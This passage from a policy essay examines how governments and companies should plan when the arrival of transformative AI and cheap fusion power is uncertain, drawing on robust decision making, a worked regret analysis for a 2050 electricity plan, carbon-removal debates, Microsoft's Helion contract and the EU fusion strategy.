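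These dates are for AI, and a fusion plant would come later. The hypothetical fusion project described earlier took 11.5 years even with a million AI engineers. Adding that to Ord's median gives a first plant around 2050, and his 10% chance of AI by about 2029 becomes a 10% chance of a plant by about 2040. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that a country should not rely on AI to deliver fusion before 2040.

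Ord expects officials who hear about this uncertainty to make one of two mistakes. Some will choose whichever date suits them, because experts consider it credible. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Others will wait for the experts to agree, which with AI may not happen until only crude, hurried measures are possible.

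Waiting for better information is less dangerous with fusion, because people can see a power plant being built for years before it supplies electricity. But the alternative may also take many years to build, so a country still has to decide well before it needs the electricity.

### Which dates deserve the most weight?

*Hedging* means preparing for a bad case more than its probability alone would justify, because being unprepared would do so much harm. Ord wants governments to hedge more against transformative AI arriving early, but he thinks people who already work on AI risk may hedge too much and neglect projects that take five years or more. A book, for example, takes about five years to have an effect. Ord sees a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives within that time, so a new book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

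Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates the likelihood of each date from *leverage*, which is how much a given effort would achieve if that date were right. It compares worlds in which AI can do all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. A later date can increase leverage because it leaves more time to raise money, train researchers and understand the problem. People often assume that the earliest world offers the most leverage, because few others will have prepared for it and AI is more likely to escape human control.

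Two Forethought researchers also estimated how good the long-term future would be in each world if people kept control. One estimated that it would be 29% better with a 2035 date than with a 2027 date, and the other 54% better. Someone might be able to cut the risk of losing control by one percentage point in the 2035 world. If both dates are equally likely, that person should focus on 2027 only if the same effort would cut the risk there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points. The researchers think people who can start work on the problem immediately may meet that condition, while donors probably do not. They also say they might have reached a different ranking on another day, so the method is more useful than the numbers.

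Sarma and colleagues describe the usual defence of planning mainly for early arrival. If powerful AI comes in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, the harm could be severe. If it comes in 2050, the staff trained and testing laboratories built early will still be useful. But the same reasoning could justify almost any amount of spending, and rules written too soon can protect large companies from smaller rivals. Sarma and colleagues therefore let the planning assumption depend on the decision. They would have security agencies assume the earlier plausible dates, while governments could expand help for displaced workers as job losses appear, if the programmes were already in place.

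An electricity ministry should instead hedge against fusion arriving late. If cheap fusion arrives early, the country will have paid too much for some wind farms, but if fusion arrives late and the country has built nothing else, it will run short of electricity or burn more gas. A security agency and an electricity ministry could therefore both accept Ord's whole forecast, and the agency would still be right to prepare for 2030 and the ministry for a 2050 without fusion.

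### Planning when people dispute the probabilities

Weighting each date by its probability works only if planners can agree on the probabilities. Researchers at RAND developed *robust decision making* for cases when they can't. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes it as an alternative to planning around a single best estimate of the future. In slides for CSPO, a science policy centre, Robert Lempert calls this doing the analysis backwards. Analysts start with a proposed plan, test it on a computer against hundreds or thousands of possible futures, and look for conditions the failures have in common. They then change the plan to cope with those conditions and test it again.

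Lempert's example is the Port of Los Angeles, which had to decide whether to strengthen its terminals against a sea-level rise of a metre or more. Scientists disagreed about how likely that rise was, so the analysts asked how likely it would have to be to make strengthening at the next scheduled upgrade worth the money. Only one of the four facilities they examined was a serious candidate, which meant the port could decide about the other three while scientists still disagreed.

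*Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) lists *assumption-based planning* as one ingredient of the method. James Dewar and his colleagues at RAND first developed it for the US Army. Planners write down everything their plan takes for granted, then pick out the assumptions that could fail during the plan's lifetime and would ruin it if they did. For each of these, they choose a signpost (an observable event that would show the assumption failing), actions that make the assumption more likely to hold, and actions that limit the damage if it doesn't. If the assumption is "cheap fusion by 2040", a country might pay for tests of wall materials to make that more likely, and also get permits for wind farms in case it fails.

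The Dutch researcher Marjolijn Haasnoot and her colleagues added a map of choices, in an approach they named *dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013). Planners ask when each measure would stop being good enough, and define that point by conditions rather than a date. A dike might protect a town until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres, after which the town would need a higher dike, a storm barrier or a new location. Planners don't need to know what year the sea will reach that limit. They only have to measure the sea level and leave enough time to carry out the next measure.

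In *Tough enough?* (2020), the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad examine the rule that a plan should be good enough in many different futures. One of their concerns is that the rule may depend on hidden probabilities. An analyst could change which plan looks robust by testing against 900 futures with early fusion and 100 with late fusion, or the other way round. The Port of Los Angeles study suggests a sensible response: calculate the probability at which the best choice changes. People can then argue about whether the true probability is above or below that threshold, which is easier than agreeing on the probability itself.

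### An electricity plan to 2050

Suppose a country needs another 200 terawatt-hours (TWh) of clean electricity a year by 2050. (All numbers in this example are invented.) Wind, solar, storage and nuclear fission could supply it for 100 units of money if builders added 10 TWh of annual output each year from 2030. If AI helps make fusion cheap, about 50 fusion plants of 500 megawatts could supply the same amount for 60 units. Because other countries would also want these plants, a buyer would wait four years in a queue, and construction would take another six. Any fusion plants the country needs by 2050 must therefore use a design proven by 2040.

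If the electricity is missing, the country burns gas. That costs 10 units for each year of the full shortfall, including the damage to the climate. The ministry considers three plans:

- It signs contracts now for all 200 TWh, using existing technology.
- It waits for fusion. If there is still no fusion in 2050, it gives up and spends three years on permits and 20 on building.
- It builds half with existing technology by 2040, and spends 5 units on permits and sites for the rest. In 2040 it chooses fusion or existing technology for the second half.

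| Plan | Fusion proves itself by 2040 | In 2045 | Not by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract for everything now | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Wait for fusion | 60 | 110 | 230 |
| Build half, decide in 2040 | 85 | 105 | 105 |

A planner can compare these plans by their *regret*, which is how much more each plan costs than the best plan for the future that actually happens. The largest possible regret is 130 units if the country waits, 40 if it contracts for everything, and 25 if it builds half and then decides.

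Suppose one adviser thinks fusion has a 10% chance of proving itself by 2040 and another thinks 40%, and both consider the other two futures equally likely. For the first adviser, the average cost is 100 units for contracting now, 103 for deciding in 2040 and 159 for waiting. For the second, it is 100, 97 and 126. Although their probabilities differ by a factor of four, both advisers reject waiting, and for each of them the other two plans differ by only 3 units. Contracting now is the best plan if the chance is below 25%, deciding in 2040 is best between 25% and 72%, and waiting is best only above 72%.

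The first half of the building work belongs in the plan whatever happens. So do new power lines, which fusion plants would need as much as wind farms do. Spending 5 units on permits lets the ministry wait past 2037, when it would otherwise have to decide in order to finish on time. It could also choose sites that suit fission plants or batteries, so that the sites keep their value if fusion fails. In that case, builders would use existing technology for the second half and would have to start on it in 2040.

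The ministry can set dates for checking whether fusion is on course:

| By the end of | Signpost | If it has happened | If it has not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | A private machine gets more energy from fusion than its heating puts into the plasma | Reserve sites for fusion plants | Reserve sites that suit fission or batteries |
| 2034 | AI correctly predicts, before the tests, how neutrons damage several wall metals | Bring the later reviews forward | Assume materials tests will take their full time |
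| 2038 | A plant anywhere has sold fusion electricity for a year | Negotiate a price | Prepare contracts for existing technology |
| 2040 | That price is below the cost of existing technology | Order fusion plants | Start building the second half |

Other well-known dates would be less useful. The European Commission expects construction of ITER to finish in 2033 and operation with deuterium and tritium to start in 2036, but ITER will not supply electricity to a grid. Another delay might also have more to do with managing a huge international project than with fusion.

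Sarma and colleagues doubt that signposts can trigger decisions automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, but no single one changed policy much. People found it hard to define the milestones in advance and argued afterwards about what they meant. This is less of a problem for fusion, because electricity output is easy to measure. But the ministry should still write down who must act and reserve the money for the fallback, or a future minister may decide to give fusion another two years.

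### Carbon removal in climate plans

Climate researchers use computer models to find affordable ways of limiting global warming. Many of the pathways they find depend on removing billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air after 2050, for example by growing crops, burning them in power plants and burying the carbon dioxide. This is partly because the models give less weight to costs further in the future. At a discount rate of 5% a year, removing a tonne for $200 in 2070 counts as only about $23 today, so it looks cheaper than avoiding a tonne now for $50.

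In *The trouble with negative emissions* (2016), Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters called this reliance on carbon removal an unjust and high-stakes gamble. They supported research into it, but wanted governments to cut emissions on the assumption that it would not work at scale. Klaus Lackner and other scientists replied in the journal *Science* that this attitude would sideline technologies the world might need. Both sides wanted the research, so they disagreed less than it seemed. A country can pay for carbon removal as a hedge without using its expected success as a reason to emit more today.

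Evidence since then mostly supports the warning. The 2024 edition of *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* estimated that people remove about two billion tonnes a year, nearly all of it by planting and managing forests and only about 1.3 million tonnes by newer methods. Pathways consistent with the Paris climate agreement need a total of seven to nine billion tonnes a year by 2050. To supply even one billion of that, the newer methods would have to double in size about every two and a half years. Solar power has grown faster than that, so it is possible. But machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air have so far fallen well short of forecasts.

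Most of the people who would bear the loss are young or not yet born. If governments count on removing five billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from 2050 to 2100 and it never happens, the 250 billion tonnes not removed would warm the world by about another 0.1°C, by the UN climate panel's best estimate. There would also be no good fallback, because nobody can undo past emissions without the technology that failed.

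### Betting on AI to solve climate change

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has made a similar argument about AI. At a conference in Washington in October 2024, he said the world would miss its climate goals anyway, and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than hold AI back. He has since invested in the company Pacific Fusion. According to Antena 3, he said at its ground-breaking in August 2026 that if fusion supplied most of America's electricity, it would solve all the problems created by AI's energy needs.

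In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency projected that data centres would emit at most about 500 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2035. The world's energy system emits about 38 billion tonnes a year, so that is about five days of its emissions. If AI brought forward the end of the world's energy emissions by two months, it would make up for more than ten years of data centres at that level.

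But this compares AI with no AI, and the practical choice is usually between gas and cleaner power for data centres. Insisting on clean power might slow AI research a little, and Schmidt's bet makes sense only if that small delay would matter a great deal. For fusion it probably wouldn't, since tests and construction take most of the time. The agency also estimated that wide use of existing AI tools could cut emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, but it saw no momentum towards this. People would have to install the tools and change how they run factories and power grids.

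If the bet fails, AI companies will still have sold their services, while the extra warming will affect everyone, and people in hot, poor countries most. Schmidt would lose his investment in fusion, but he gains if governments let data centres grow.

### Microsoft's contract for fusion power

Microsoft signed its contract with Helion in May 2023. Helion (2023) said the plant would be online by 2028 and would reach at least 50 megawatts after a year of increasing its output.

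Helion has since become vaguer. *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reports that the company now promises "initial operations" in 2028 on its website without defining them. An executive said the plant would "in no universe" reach its full 50 megawatts that year. She said the contract requires the plant to be on the grid and operating by the end of 2028, which may or may not mean supplying electricity. Helion also stopped promising that its prototype would produce more electricity than it uses, and now aims only to show that it can make some electricity from fusion. By November 2026 it expected full power by the end of 2030, according to *What the CEO of America's Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants* (Heatmap News, 2026). That is only about a year later than the 2023 announcement implied, but Helion has also made its definition of success easier to meet.

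Some physicists doubt that the design will work at all. In a 2026 paper, Timothée Nicolas argued that a machine like Helion's prototype probably could not produce enough fusion energy to cover its losses. Helion replied that it can recover electricity far more efficiently than older estimates suggest. Helion publishes less about its research than its rivals do, so outsiders find the dispute hard to judge.

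Microsoft has protected itself well against a delay in Helion's fusion plant. The plant would add 50 megawatts to the 40,000 megawatts of clean power that Microsoft has under contract, or about 0.1%, according to figures in The Spokesman-Review's *Microsoft AI demands more power. Can a WA fusion company supply it?*. Helion's chief executive told CNBC that the company must pay penalties if it fails, Nuclear Engineering International reported. However, the companies kept the financial terms secret, according to Fox Business' *Microsoft signs historic agreement with Helion Energy to buy fusion power*. So if the date slips, most of the direct loss falls on Helion and its investors, who knew the risk when they invested.

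Some of the loss could fall on other people. Microsoft's new data centres near the Helion site could use a third as much electricity as Seattle. The local utility protects nearby customers by requiring Microsoft to bring its own power after a temporary period. But Microsoft would then buy more renewable and hydroelectric power elsewhere in the region, and analysts told The Spokesman-Review that this competition raises other people's bills. Helion's 50-megawatt plant is too small to have much effect on this. Tom Lyon of the University of Michigan calls the contract "greenwashing" because it makes Microsoft look committed to clean power without committing it to much.

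American taxpayers may soon share the risk of Helion's fusion work. In October 2026 the US Department of Commerce signed a letter of intent to give Helion up to $175 million for research on the high-voltage switches its machines need. The government would receive a non-voting stake worth the same amount in return, according to OKdiario's *Hasta 175 millones de dólares para fabricar chips en casa*. Helion also wants Congress to extend a tax credit for clean manufacturing. The stake could become very valuable if fusion works. Even if it doesn't, other industries may be able to use the switches.

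### Europe's fusion strategy

On December 2, 2026, the European Commission published its first fusion strategy, a year later than planned. The Commission wants Europe to have, by 2034, the technology, industry, finance and laws it needs to start building commercial plants, according to ABC Color's *La UE quiere estar lista en 2034 para construir sus primeras centrales* (2026). Some reports overstated this goal, including Europinione's *L'UE punta sulla fusione per il futuro energetico, ma mancano i fondi* (2026), which said that commercial use would begin in 2034.

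Even that may be too early. EPRS (2026), a European Parliament research briefing from May 2026, says fusion might be ready for industrial use in the second half of the century. Germany is more hopeful and wants a demonstration plant by the end of the 2030s and a commercial one in the 2040s, as News.at's *Fusionsenergie soll Europas Energieunabhängigkeit stärken* reports.

The strategy does not make Europe's electricity supply depend on any of these dates. Dan Jørgensen, the energy commissioner, said Europe must keep expanding renewable energy. Much of the rest of the strategy is slow work that AI can't do alone, such as drafting a safety law before 2030, training workers and building a facility in Spain to test materials. If fusion came in 2060, this work would have started too soon, but most of it would still be useful.

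Taxpayers would bear most of the loss from a delay. The Commission has proposed spending €5.8 billion on ITER and supporting facilities between 2028 and 2034, which is less than €2 a year for each EU resident. The two new pilot facilities are a larger risk for their host countries. The Commission would support their design, but interested governments and companies would have to pay for, build and run them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils fusion energy roadmap, pledging power plants and pilot facilities*. Private companies would then build the first commercial plants, with public money covering part of the risk. As governments take on more of that risk, companies have less reason to give honest dates.

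One safeguard is to pay in stages. A July 2026 open letter published by CATF (2026), a clean-energy group, asked the EU to release money only as companies show measurable progress. That would limit the loss from a design that fails early, but it would work less well if the stages were vague, as Helion's change from "net electricity" to "electricity" shows.

The strategy faces its first test by the end of 2027, when the Commission wants to have chosen sites for both pilot facilities. EU governments have not agreed on the research budget. To run in the early 2030s, the facilities would have to be built in about five years, and nobody has built machines of this kind before. If no government has offered to pay for one by the end of 2027, planners elsewhere in Europe should move their own fusion dates back.
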